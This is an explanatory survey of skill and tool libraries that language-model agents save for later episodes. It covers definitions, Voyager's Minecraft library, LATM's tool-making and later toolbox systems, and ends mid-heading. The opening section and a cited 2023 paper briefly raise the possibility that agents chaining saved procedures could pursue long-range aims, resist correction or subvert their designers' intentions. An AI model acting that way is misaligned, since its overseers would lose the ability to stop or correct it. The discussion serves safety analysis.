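# Skill and Tool Libraries That AI Agents Write for Later Episodes

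## What is a skill library, and what does it carry between episodes?

A skill library is a store of reusable procedures that an AI agent can search and load while it works. Such an agent is a program built around a large language model, a neural network that continues text. It acts by writing commands that other software carries out, such as running code, editing files or querying a website. A library entry may be a piece of code, a page of instructions, or a folder that holds both. People write some entries, and agents add others by saving a method that worked on one job so that a later run or a different agent can use it. An early and much-cited example is Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft and stores its own code as it goes. Researchers study skill libraries partly because they might make agents more capable without retraining. The libraries also raise a safety question,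 because a chain of short runs that hand things on to each other might come to behave like one agent with long-range aims, and it is not obvious what it would take to stop or correct such a chain.

### A saved file and a blank context

A language model by itself retains nothing from one use to the next, so *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) calls such models "stateless." The model can draw only on its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its context window, which is the text the surrounding software gives it. An agent runs the model in a loop. The model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the output to the context, and the model writes the next command. When the run ends, the software discards the context, and the weights are unchanged.

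Suppose a small firm asks an agent every month to turn a supplier's invoice file into entries for its accounting system. In January, after two failed imports, the agent finds that the supplier writes the day before the month and that the last line of the file is a total rather than an invoice. It writes a short script that handles both, and the import succeeds. If nothing from January survives, a fresh run in February hits the same two failures and has to work out the fixes again, perhaps less well. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with coding agents in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), where an agent that has fixed a common programming fault a hundred times treats the next instance as new. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in a blog post quoted by VentureBeat that "each new session begins with no memory of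 what came before."

If the January run saves its script to disk with a line describing what the script is for, the February run can read that line and run the script. The model is the same in both months, so the only difference is the saved file. This works only if the file survives, something puts it or its description into the February context, and the agent can run it. As *Memorix* (2026) describes, agents usually leave patches, intermediate results and tool outputs as ordinary files in the project directory, and later runs re-read them. The software injects files of standing rules, such as AGENTS.md, in full before the loop starts.

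### Episodes, sessions and the harness

An episode is one bounded run of an agent on a task, after which the software discards its working context. The January import is an episode and the February import is another. A session is one continuous period of use, and the interface sets its limits: a chat window that stays open all afternoon, say. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of agents on long tasks, point out that the two often come apart. A user may give three unrelated jobs in one afternoon, which makes three episodes in a session, and a single overnight job may span two sessions if the system preserves its state in between. Chen and colleagues blame some of the confusion in the memory literature on this, since "long-term" sometimes means beyond the episode and sometimes beyond the session. (Anthropic's "session" in the quotation above means work inside one context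 window, which is closer to an episode.)

The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, files and context. It runs the loop, executes commands, retries failures, and reads and writes any memory the system has, so the model has a library only if the harness provides one. The harness can also extend a single episode past the limits of the context window by summarising earlier steps, whereas a library carries information from one episode to the next. Chen and colleagues distinguish the length of a task, the amount of text a model can attend to, and the persistence of information in the system, and note that any of these can vary without the others. For example, a model with an enormous context window still has nothing from earlier episodes if every run starts with an empty context.

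A tool is a function with a fixed interface that an agent can call, such as a web search or a command that writes a file. A skill is a stored procedure, written as code, instructions or both, that an agent can load and reuse. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the two by structure. In their definition, a tool performs one operation, while a skill has several ordered steps, conditions for its use and a criterion for being finished. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of libraries that change over time, distinguishes them by history instead. The same Python function is a tool if a developer supplied it and a skill if the agent proposed it, revised it after failures and maintains it, so the code alone doesn't show which it is. Li's criterion is more useful here because it counts even simple functions as skills when agents write them for their own later use.

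A skill library is a searchable store of skills or tools that persists between an agent's episodes. Li calls a library dynamic when its contents can change as the agent gathers evidence, and writes the change from one state to the next as L(t) → L(t+1). In a static library, the two states are the same unless someone outside releases an update.

### What a skill is not

A plan is also a procedure, but an agent makes it for the job at hand and drops it afterwards. "First inspect the file, then try an import, then fix what fails" is a plan. It could become a skill if the agent saved it in a form that agents could find and follow in later episodes.

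Remembered facts are harder to distinguish from skills. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* divides an agent's long-term memory into records of past events (episodic), knowledge about the world (semantic) and knowledge of how to act (procedural). Its example of a stored fact is "there is no dishwasher in kitchen", which an agent notes for later attempts after reflecting on a failed one. Its example of a stored procedure is Voyager's code. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that serve one user over a long period, uses the same split in its files, with MEMORY.md for the user's current circumstances and SKILL.md files for rules and workflows. The boundary is still blurry. "This supplier writes the day first" is a fact, and "check the date order before importing" is a one-line procedure that follows from it. Li counts short written lessons like the second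 as skills and treats saved records of past runs as a borderline case, depending on whether an agent can invoke the record as a procedure.

An engineer could also store know-how in the model's weights, for example by training it on a thousand successful invoice imports. Li includes such trained add-ons among the things that researchers call skills. Trained know-how can be seen only in the model's behaviour, changed only by more training, and moved only to compatible models, whereas a person can open a script, read it, correct a line or delete it, and a different model can often use it. The narrower sense of skill covers stored code or text and excludes trained know-how.

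*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* argues that writing new procedures is much riskier for an agent than writing down events or facts, because a faulty procedure introduces bugs and might let the agent subvert its designers' intentions. This warning applies to the narrow sense too. The paper argued the point in 2023 without measuring it, but the invoice case fits, since a wrong note about the supplier may mislead the next run, while a wrong script will post wrong entries every month until somebody checks.

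### The formal definition and its origin

Jiang and colleagues write a skill as four parts, S = (C, π, T, R). Their notation uses O for what the agent can observe, G for its possible goals, A for its basic actions, H for the history of the run so far and Σ for the skill library. Applied to the invoice script:

- C is the applicability condition, a function O × G → {0, 1}. It gives 1 when the skill suits the situation, here when the folder holds a file from this supplier and the goal is to load it into the accounts.
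- π is the policy, a function O × H → A ∪ Σ. From what the agent observes and has already done, it yields the next step. That may be a basic action, such as swapping day and month in a row, or a call to another skill, such as one that checks account codes.
- T is the termination condition, a function O × H × G → {0, 1}. It gives 1 when the skill is over, successfully or not: the converted rows add up to the total on the last line, or the file turns out to be unreadable.
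- R is the interface, meaning the name, the parameters and what comes back. For example, `convert_invoices(file, month)` returns the location of the converted file.

Jiang and colleagues justify the four parts by describing what a skill would lose without each one. Without C, nothing marks when the skill applies. Without T, a caller can't tell when to resume, so skills can't be chained. Without R, other programs can't invoke the procedure, and without π, the skill is only a label. Real systems follow this definition loosely. They note that C is often a score with a cut-off, and that C and T may be part of the surrounding software. For a written checklist, T may just be the model's judgement that it has reached the end.

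*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill by a different triple: a main instruction document, a set of supporting resources, and conditions for use. It has no separate termination component because guidance on judging completion belongs in the instruction document. Compared with the definition by Jiang and colleagues, which is closer to what happens when a skill runs, this one is closer to the files stored on disk.

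Most of the four-part definition comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. In the field's standard model, the Markov decision process (MDP), the agent observes a state, takes an action, and one step later receives a reward and a new state. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, observed that this model cannot represent a course of action that lasts several steps, and they added one called an option. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start, the policy π gives the probability of each action while it runs, and β gives the probability that it stops in each state. In their example of opening a door, I contains the states in which a door is present, π covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and β ends the option once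 the door is open. After selecting an option, the agent acts according to π until the option stops, then chooses again.

An ordinary action is an option that lasts one step, so the same mathematics covers a muscle twitch and a trip to a distant city. Treating a long sequence of actions as a single choice is called temporal abstraction. Options can also select other options, just as a skill's π can call another skill. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still describes options as the most widely used formalism for extended actions.

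In the translation to language-model agents, I becomes C and β becomes T. Jiang and colleagues add R because agents and other programs need to call a skill by name, whereas a higher-level policy selects options implicitly. A more important difference for libraries is that the file defining a skill remains after an episode ends, so another episode can load it, or edit it first. A running skill still stops when the episode ends, as Sutton and colleagues specify for options. Because skills persist and can be edited, Li extends the definition with a time index and three more fields: how to revise the skill, what check a revision must pass, and which version replaced which.

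### The life of a skill

Surveys divide the process differently. Jiang and colleagues count seven stages and Li counts eight, with more weight on record-keeping. In plain terms a skill goes through the following, often with loops back:

1. Somebody writes it. An agent notices a method worth keeping, usually after a success, and turns the messy record of what it did into something general. The January script might still contain the name of January's file, and this is the point at which the agent should take that out.
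2. The system tests it, for instance by running the script on an old file with a known total. Li calls the result of passing "admission", and regards this gate between candidate and library as the most important boundary in the whole process, since agents can produce plausible skills cheaply.
3. The system stores it with a name, a description and ideally a note on where it came from.
4. A later episode retrieves it. The search typically compares the new task with the stored descriptions, so a bad description can hide a good skill.
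5. The agent runs it, or follows it if it is text.
6. Someone revises it when the supplier changes its file format. Revision can go wrong too, and some systems guard against that: one called PSN undoes a restructuring if success on three recent tasks falls by more than 20 per cent.
7. The system deletes it, or sets it aside, once it is useless or harmful.

Deletion has long received the least attention. In 2023, *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* described both modifying and deleting memories as understudied. Li's survey lists pruning among ten standard operations on a library, but cautions that a system that can add skills has not necessarily learned to remove them. Some changes to the library happen inside an episode, when the agent saves a file before it finishes. The rest happen in an outer loop, a process that runs across episodes and keeps, changes or deletes what they produce.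 The outer loop may be a person managing a folder, a scheduled program, or another agent.

### Code, prose and folders

The invoice skill could take several forms. A code function gives the same output for the same input, so it is easy to test, but it breaks when the file format changes. A written workflow ("check the date order; drop the last line if it is a total; compare the sums") is easy to read and may survive a small format change, because the model interprets it afresh each time. However, the model can interpret the same instruction differently from one run to the next, and conventional software tests do not apply.

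A packaged folder combines prose and code. It holds an instruction file, commonly named SKILL.md, along with scripts and reference documents. The agent sees only a short description until it decides to open the rest. Jiang and colleagues point out a problem specific to this format: if the prose and the code disagree, the agent has to choose between them.

### Two kinds of horizon

A system's task horizon is the length of work that it can complete. METR, a research organisation, tracks this for AI systems on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It estimates the task length, in human expert time, at which an agent succeeds half the time, which is different from how long the agent can run unattended. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that the system can replace. Because the labour must be serial,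 METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems, which many people could do in parallel, as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Goal horizon, a separate quantity, is how far in the future an outcome can be and still affect a system's choices. A closely related formal quantity in reinforcement learning is the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. Sutton and colleagues define the value of a state as the expected sum of rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ and so on, where each r is a reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about 0.6 per cent of its full value; with γ = 0.99, it counts for about 61 per cent. In episodic tasks, the sum ends with the episode, so later rewards don't count. These formulas describe what a training process rewards, but they don't establish whether a trained language model's choices follow the same cut-off.

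The two horizons can differ widely. Suppose an agent moves a large program from one version of a programming language to the next by compiling it, repairing the first error the compiler reports, and compiling again. Each repair exposes new errors, so the repairs have to be done in sequence, and the job might take an engineer weeks. If the agent finishes, its task horizon is long. But its goal horizon is short, because each choice depends only on the result of the next compilation, a minute away. Conversely, a system that can manage only five-minute jobs might choose among them based on their expected effects next year.

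An agent is myopic if only outcomes within its own episode, or within a fixed number of steps, shape its choices. The January invoice run ends when the import succeeds, and the saved script is useful only in February, so that later benefit doesn't affect a myopic agent's choices.

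## How did Voyager build and reuse its Minecraft skills?

*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents a Minecraft agent built around GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had released earlier that year. Minecraft suits an experiment on accumulated skills because it sets no final goal and its items depend on one another in a "tech tree". A player needs a wooden pickaxe to collect cobblestone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron pickaxe to mine diamond.

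Voyager receives a text description of the game (inventory, nearby blocks, health, position) instead of images, and it acts by writing JavaScript programs that call Mineflayer, a package of functions for controlling a Minecraft character. In each short episode, GPT-4 proposes a task, makes up to four attempts at a program that completes it, and moves on whether or not it succeeded. Wang and colleagues designed Voyager to build a new prompt for every request instead of continuing a conversation, so any information GPT-4 has about earlier tasks comes from stored files or the state of the game world.

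### How Voyager picks a task

Voyager gets its tasks from what Wang and colleagues call the automatic curriculum, a GPT-4 prompt containing a fixed goal ("discover as many diverse things as possible"), the character's current state, and lists of completed and failed tasks. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, adds background by writing and answering questions about the game, optionally using a Minecraft wiki. GPT-4 then outputs one short task, such as crafting a pickaxe or killing a zombie.

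The prompt's rules require a task that is new but within reach. A character that starts in a desert should therefore gather sand and cactus before it looks for iron. At first, the prompt covers little beyond basic inventory, equipment, position and nearby blocks. After 10 or 15 completed tasks, it also includes details such as biome, health and the time of day.

Another rule bars tasks whose outcome the text description can't confirm. It excludes placing four torches, for example, because checking that would require seeing the screen. It also excludes building, planting and trading. This leaves a curriculum made up mostly of tasks Voyager can verify from an inventory list, so its library leans towards gathering, crafting, smelting and fighting.

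### Writing, repairing and checking a program

For each task, GPT-4 receives the available control functions, up to five skills from the library, and the current state. After a failed attempt, it also receives its previous program and what went wrong. Before writing code, it has to explain any failure and plan the steps.

Some information about failures comes from messages in the game's chat that describe progress, for instance that the character needs seven more iron ingots for a chestplate. Wang and colleagues wrote such messages into the control functions and instruct GPT-4 to include them in its own programs. The JavaScript interpreter also reports errors. In one of the paper's examples, a program tries to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and after the error GPT-4 rewrites it to craft a wooden axe from acacia planks.

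A program can run without errors and still fail its task, so the last check is a separate GPT-4 prompt that Wang and colleagues call self-verification. GPT-4 receives the task and the character's state after the program has run, then returns true or false, with advice on what to do next if false. If it returns true, Voyager saves the program as a skill. After four failed rounds, Voyager adds the task to the list of failed tasks, and the curriculum may propose it again later.

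The verifier judges success from the evidence a program leaves behind, because it doesn't watch the program run. In one worked example in its prompt, two oak logs and two spruce logs count as success at mining three logs. In another, a piece of rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the character killed a zombie. That inference is usually right, but flesh left over from an earlier fight would look the same. Wang and colleagues also report that the verifier missed some successes, such as when it failed to recognise spider string as a sign that the character had beaten a spider.

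### Storage and search

Once the verifier accepts a program, GPT-3.5 writes a description of it in at most six sentences. An embedding model then converts the description into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The library is a database that stores each program as a value, with the vector of its description as the key.

To search the library, GPT-3.5 first writes a general suggestion for solving the new task. The system combines this with the latest feedback from the game, turns the result into a vector, and retrieves the five skills whose descriptions have the closest vectors. GPT-4 then receives the full code of those skills. The search runs again in every round, so an error message can bring up a skill that the first search missed. This search serves as the applicability condition in Jiang and colleagues' four-part definition of a skill. It is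 a rough substitute because it ranks skills by similarity without testing whether any of them fits.

The skill search seems to have worked well at this scale. Wang and colleagues tested 309 searches, and the right skill ranked first in 80.2 per cent and among the top five in 96.5 per cent.

According to a note on the released code, also titled *Voyager*, the system saves a new skill as a new version when it has the same name as an old one. It has no procedure for retiring skills and doesn't record how they relate to each other. The aim was to grow the library, and 160 rounds of play may be too few for clutter to matter much.

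### A wooden pickaxe, from proposal to reuse

The following example combines worked examples from Voyager's prompts, since Wang and colleagues don't print a full log of one skill's history. Suppose the curriculum proposes crafting a wooden pickaxe. GPT-4's first program leaves the character with a crafting table, six spruce planks and four sticks, but no pickaxe. The verifier returns false, notes that the character has the materials, and advises using three planks and two sticks at the crafting table. GPT-4 adds the missing step, the pickaxe appears in the inventory, and the verifier returns true. The system then saves the program as `craftWoodenPickaxe`.

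Some tasks later, the curriculum proposes mining cobblestone. The search returns `craftWoodenPickaxe` among its five results, and GPT-4 writes `mineCobblestone`. This program looks for a wooden pickaxe in the inventory and calls `craftWoodenPickaxe` if there is none. It then equips the pickaxe, explores until it finds stone, and mines eight blocks. Once `mineCobblestone` is saved, a program for building a furnace can call it in one line without handling pickaxes itself. To support this reuse, Wang and colleagues tell GPT-4 that other functions will build on its code, so the code should be generic and check for the items it needs.

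Skills that they print from the actual library nest in the same way. `catchFiveFishSafely` calls `craftFishingRod`, and a program for smelting iron calls `craftFurnace`.

One of these printed skills also shows that a skill can succeed once and still be faulty. `craftWoodenPlanks` searches the inventory for a log and, if it finds none, calls another skill to mine one. It then chooses the type of plank from the result of the original search. If the character started without a log, that result is empty, and the program tries to craft an item with no name. The skill therefore fails whenever it has to call the mining skill. Presumably the verifier checked a run that began with a log. Another printed skill, `fillBucketWithWater`, never checks that the character has a bucket. When such a fault causes an error, the error goes back to GPT-4 and the repair loop can work around it, but any skill that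 calls the faulty one inherits the problem.

### What people fixed in advance

Voyager uses GPT-4 only through OpenAI's paid API and never trains it, so the model's weights stay fixed. People wrote all the prompt rules and the overall goal. The system repeats that goal in each curriculum prompt to guide play over the long run, while each episode deals with one task.

Voyager builds its skills from ready-made control functions. `killMob` walks up to a creature, fights it and collects what it drops. `mineBlock` finds blocks of a given kind within 32 blocks of the character and digs them out. Voyager therefore never learns to walk, aim or dig, so Wang and colleagues do not compare it with agents that play from screen images using a simulated keyboard and mouse. The harness also revives a dead character with its inventory intact and picks up its crafting table and furnace after each program.

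In Voyager, only the stored files change, and they hold more than skills. The project's page *Learned Skill Libraries* lists the contents of a saved run as the skill code, the completed and failed tasks, stored answers about the game, a memory of chests and a record of events. Removing the skill library therefore leaves Voyager with some memory between episodes.

### The comparison with other agents

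In 2023, no agent built on a language model worked in Minecraft without modification, so Wang and colleagues adapted three general agents. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting. Reflexion adds a step to ReAct for reflecting on mistakes, and in these tests it also received execution errors and Voyager's verifier. AutoGPT splits a large goal into smaller ones and works through them. It received game feedback and execution errors, but had no verifier, curriculum or library. Wang and colleagues told all three agents to explore and collect as many items as possible, and ran each method three times for 160 prompting iterations, each a round of writing or revising a program.

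Voyager found 63 different items on average. The item lists for AutoGPT's three runs average 19, which gives the paper's ratio of 3.3. ReAct and Reflexion never found more than five. The journal version of *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives the ratio as 3.1 and leaves the other headline figures unchanged. Voyager also travelled 2.3 times the distance, and one of its runs crossed twelve kinds of terrain, while no run of the other agents crossed more than five.

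Voyager's most quoted result, that it reached tech-tree milestones up to 15.3 times faster, comes from the easiest milestone, a wooden tool, which took Voyager 6 iterations on average and AutoGPT 92. Voyager was 8.5 times faster for stone tools and 6.4 times faster for iron tools. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, and it did so in one run out of three.

The 15.3 figure is somewhat suspect. The paper credits AutoGPT with a wooden tool in all three runs, but the item list for one run contains no tools. The paper also reports that AutoGPT took an average of 135 ± 103 iterations to reach iron tools. If the ±103 is a standard deviation, three runs that each ended by iteration 160 could not have produced it. The gap was clearly large, but the exact multiple means little.

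### How much did the library contribute?

The three other agents differ from Voyager in several ways at once, so the better evidence comes from ablations, in which Wang and colleagues removed or replaced one part of Voyager and ran it again. Replacing the curriculum with randomly chosen items cut the number of discoveries by 93 per cent, because many tasks came up before the character could do them. Removing the verifier cut it by 73 per cent. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 writing the code as with GPT-3.5.

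Wang and colleagues report that without the skill library, Voyager keeps pace at first but plateaus later. The tech-tree results fit this description. Without the library, Voyager needed 7 iterations to make a wooden tool, 9 for stone and 29 for iron, compared with 6, 11 and 21 with it. Even without the library, it would have made a wooden tool 13 times faster than AutoGPT, so almost none of its well-known speed-up over AutoGPT comes from stored skills. The library did help with iron tools. Voyager also reached diamond in one of three runs with the library and none of three without it, but that is a difference of only one run.

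One would expect a skill library to help late in a run. Crafting a wooden pickaxe takes a few calls to the control functions, so looking up old code saves little. A diamond tool requires everything below it in the tech tree, and by then having working code for most of the steps saves a lot of writing. The experiment stopped at 160 iterations, perhaps before this advantage had much time to grow.

I would be wary, though, of ranking the parts by how much performance fell when each was removed. The verifier determines which programs Voyager saves as well as when it moves on to the next task, so some of the 73 per cent drop may come from a worse library. The curriculum also affects the library, because it determines which skills Voyager attempts.

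### A new world, and a borrowed library

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the skills carried over to a newly generated world, where the character started with an empty inventory. They set four tasks: obtaining a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. GPT-4 split each task into steps, so the automatic curriculum did not choose them. Each method had three attempts at each task, with a limit of 50 iterations. The table gives the average number of iterations, with the number of successful attempts in brackets.

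| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager with its library | 19 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) |
| Voyager without a library | 36 (2 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) | none | 30 (2 of 3) |
| AutoGPT alone | none | none | none | none |

ReAct and Reflexion also failed every attempt. Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts even without a library, though Wang and colleagues present the test as evidence that Voyager can use its learned library to solve new tasks where other methods struggle. The library mainly made Voyager faster. On the three tasks that Voyager always completed both with and without it, the library cut the number of iterations by between a fifth and two fifths. That gain is useful but much smaller than the gap between Voyager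 and the other agents.

Verification probably explains much of the gap between AutoGPT alone and Voyager without a library. Both agents used GPT-4 to divide the task, and both saw game feedback and execution errors. However, AutoGPT treated a step as complete whenever the program ran without an error, so it would have moved on even if a program meant to obtain iron had produced none.

The most direct evidence for the value of Voyager's skill library comes from giving it to another agent, AutoGPT. AutoGPT had no successes without the library and four in twelve attempts with it, and nothing else changed. The skills were therefore useful in a harness other than the one that produced them. Both agents ran on GPT-4 with the same control functions and game rules, so the test doesn't show whether the skills would help a different model.

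The tasks were new in the sense that none of the four target items appears in the item lists from the three learning runs. But one of those runs had already produced diamond, gold ingots and redstone, the main ingredients, besides iron and sticks, of a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword and a compass. The new world had a different map but the same recipes. Stored code should do well under those conditions, which are easier than those in the invoice example, where the supplier may change the file format without notice.

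MineDojo's released *Voyager* code lets users repeat this kind of transfer. A user gives the program a folder containing a learned skill library, GPT-4 divides the task into sub-goals, and the agent works through them with learning switched off. Users can also load libraries from other people's runs.

### After 2023

These scores come from GPT-4, a 2023 model whose limits Wang and colleagues reported. It cost 15 times as much as GPT-3.5, sometimes proposed impossible items such as a copper sword, and tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. The choice of model made a large difference in their ablation, so the same experiment with a current model could give quite different results. A stronger model might write better skills, or it might rewrite most of them from scratch so easily that a library saves little.

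Voyager's design has stayed relevant longer than its scores. *VoyagerVision* (2025) keeps Voyager's curriculum, code-writing and checking agents and studies what visual information adds. Voyager itself could not see, so people could take over the role of the verifier or the curriculum. With that help, it built a house and a Nether portal, a gateway to another of the game's dimensions. Outside games, researchers applied the same cycle of writing, testing and storing code to language models that make their own tools.

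## How do language models make tools that later tasks reuse?

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) appeared in May 2023, the same month as Voyager, and describes a simpler way to reuse code. An expensive model writes a function once, and a cheap model calls it for every later question of the same kind. Unlike Voyager, the system, called LATM, has no game world or curriculum. Its main purpose is to save money, so it is a useful case for judging when a stored tool is worth making.

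### Making a tool and handing it over

Cai and colleagues tested LATM on sets of similar puzzles. In one set, Logical Deduction, the solver uses clues to work out the order of five objects.

GPT-4, the tool maker, first receives three questions with their answers and proposes a general Python function that solves them. For the Logical Deduction task, it wrote a function that tries all 120 possible orders and returns the one that fits the clues. If the code crashes, GPT-4 receives the error message and tries again, up to three times.

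GPT-4 then receives three more solved questions and turns each into a unit test, which calls the function and compares the result with the known answer. When a test fails, GPT-4 may correct the call but not the function. It used an error message to fix its mistake in only 2 of 60 trials. The tests were more useful as examples of how to translate a question in English into a function call. In the last step, wrapping, the system puts those examples and the function's code into a single prompt.

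GPT-3.5 Turbo, the tool user, receives the wrapped tool with each new question. It only has to translate the clues into arguments and write the function call, and Python does the searching.

LATM adds a third model, the dispatcher, so that nobody has to match a mixed stream of requests to tools by hand. The dispatcher compares each request with the list of stored tools. If one fits, it sends the request and the tool to the tool user. If none fits, a strong model or a person answers the request, and the system saves the solved example. Once the system has enough examples of the same kind, GPT-4 makes a new tool from them. Unlike Voyager's search, the dispatcher can reject every stored tool.

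GPT-3.5 chose the right tool for 95 per cent of 100 questions drawn at random from six tasks. When some of the tasks had no tool yet, it correctly decided whether to request one 96 per cent of the time. But the six tasks are very different from each other, and choosing between a word-sorting function and a meeting scheduler is much easier than choosing among hundreds of functions with overlapping purposes.

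### When does a stored tool pay for itself?

Let c be the cost of one GPT-3.5 call and C the cost of one GPT-4 call, which in 2023 was more than 15 times c. Answering n questions with GPT-4 costs nC. If GPT-4 makes a tool and GPT-3.5 uses it to answer the questions, the cost is nc + M, where M is the fixed cost of making the tool. Cai and colleagues write this as O(nc + C) because making the tool takes a limited number of GPT-4 calls. The average cost per question is c + M/n.

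Suppose a question costs 1 to answer using GPT-3.5 with the tool (c) and 15 using GPT-4 (C), and making the tool takes ten GPT-4 calls (a number assumed for illustration), so that M is 150. For one of the paper's 240-question test sets, GPT-4 would cost 3,600, and GPT-3.5 with the tool would cost 390, including the cost of making it, or about 1.6 per question. If only one question needed the tool, it would cost 151 instead of 15. The two methods break even at n = M/(C − c), which is 10.7 here, so the tool starts to save money with its eleventh use.

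In practice, the break-even point comes later. On Logical Deduction, GPT-4 produced a valid tool in only three of five trials, which raises the average cost of a working tool to 250 and the break-even point to 18 uses. If a dispatcher also reads each question, which takes one more cheap call, the break-even point rises to 20. The wrapped tool also makes every prompt longer, and someone has to supply the six solved examples.

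Using the tool always costs more than using GPT-3.5 alone, but it improves accuracy.

### Six tasks from 2023

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the arrangements that Cai and colleagues compared. Without a tool, the models reasoned in words or answered directly after seeing a few examples.

| Task | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's tool | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
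| Logical Deduction | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Closing brackets (Dyck language) | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 |
| Sorting words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 |
| Chinese remainder problems | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 |

The cheap model with a tool matched or beat the expensive model without one on every task except Logical Deduction, where it trailed by nine points. However, some of the largest gains depended little on having a strong model make the tool for a weak one. When Cai and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to make the tools itself, it succeeded in all five trials on the bracket, sorting and remainder tasks. Most of the improvement on those tasks probably came from running code instead of reasoning in words.

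On the other three tasks, GPT-3.5 failed as a tool maker in every trial, usually because its function worked only on the examples it had seen. The scores on those tasks are better evidence that a stored function can help a model that couldn't have written the function itself. For example, the scheduling score rose from 18.9 to 100 per cent.

A model that is given a tool still has to understand the question. Cai and colleagues gave GPT-4's tools to GPT-3.5 and to several older, weaker models. On Logical Deduction, GPT-3.5 scored 79.7 per cent, but four of the weaker models scored below 12 per cent with the same function. GPT-3.5 also did better with GPT-4's function than with GPT-4's written reasoning as a guide, which got it 36.8 per cent on the same task, well below its score with reasoning examples written by people.

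The design of LATM's tasks makes reuse easy. In *What Are Tools Anyway?*, a survey of tool use by language models, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out that all the questions in each LATM task need the same tool. The number of times a tool is used, n, is therefore 240 from the start, which produces the savings. In a collection of varied problems, nobody knows in advance how often a function will be useful again.

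### From one tool per problem to a shared toolbox

The systems that followed LATM tried to make tools for varied collections of problems. Much of this work used MATH, a set of competition problems in seven subjects, and TabMWP, a set of word problems about tables.

*CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023) makes a new tool for every problem, in four stages. The model first writes a general function with documentation, ignoring the particular numbers in the question. When prompted again, it decides how to apply that function to the question. A Python interpreter then runs the code, and if it fails, the model uses the error message to repair the function or the code that calls it. With this method, ChatGPT solved 59.7 per cent of the MATH problems tested. It solved 53.9 per cent when it wrote an ordinary program with the same chance to repair it, and 57.2 per cent with a version of CREATOR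 that wrote the function and its use in one step. Writing a general function seems to help a little even if it is never reused, because the model has to work out the method before it deals with the details.

Qian and colleagues also tested reuse directly by building 100 sets of three questions that applied the same idea, such as calculating profit, in different settings. ChatGPT answered 63.0 per cent correctly when it made a tool for each question, and 78.3 per cent when a correct tool from one question was available for the others. Thirty-nine sets improved and two got worse. This is good evidence that a suitable tool helps with related questions, but the researchers had grouped the questions and passed on only correct tools, which are the hard parts of running a library.

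CRAFT, which Yuan, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds its toolbox before the test. GPT-4 solves a sample of problems from the subject in Python, then rewrites the solutions as more general functions, and the system checks them and removes duplicates. *Applying Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (2026) explains that CRAFT later finds a tool by comparing the new problem with the problem that gave rise to each tool. CRAFT also has the model guess the name and documentation of a function that would help, and compares these guesses with the real names and documentation. The guessed name might well lead to a profit function first written for a bakery when the new question is about a car factory, a match that a search on the problem text alone could miss.

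ReGAL (Stengel-Eskin, Prasad and Bansal, 2024) starts from a small set of programs that already work. A model rewrites several of them together so that shared steps become functions. Seeing several programs at once lets the model look for what they share, instead of guessing from one problem which parts of its solution will be useful again. The system runs the rewritten programs to check that their results haven't changed, and it also prunes the functions.

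*TroVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024) uses neither training problems nor correct answers. It starts with an empty toolbox and a stream of test questions. For each question, a language model writes five programs in each of three modes. In import mode it uses functions from the toolbox, in create mode it writes a new helper function, and in skip mode it uses only basic Python. TroVE discards programs that crash and takes the most common answer among the rest, breaking ties by choosing the program with the fewest operations. If the chosen program contains a new function, TroVE adds that function to the toolbox.

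Every 200 questions, TroVE deletes functions from its toolbox that it has used fewer than ½ log₁₀(n) times, where n is the number of questions so far. This threshold is about 1.2 after 200 questions and 2 after 10,000, so two recorded uses are enough to keep a function up to that point.

With GPT-4, TroVE solved 72 per cent of the MATH algebra problems and ended up with 16 tools. CRAFT scored 68 per cent with 282 tools, and CREATOR 65 per cent with 875. With CodeLlama-7B, a much smaller open model, TroVE beat a baseline that wrote programs without a toolbox on all eleven datasets. Wang, Neubig and Fried ran each experiment five times and reported the best run. They also asked six people to check 100 solutions to questions about tables. The checkers took 17.5 seconds on average for a TroVE solution and 25.5 for one in basic Python, and they judged 87 per cent of the TroVE solutions correctly,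 compared with 77 per cent of those in basic Python.

*What Are Tools Anyway?*, a survey that shares three authors with TroVE, compared how much computation these methods need. It reported that CREATOR and CRAFT needed 3.8 to 6 times as much as TroVE. But it did not measure how well a model without tools would do with the same amount of computation.

### Counting second calls

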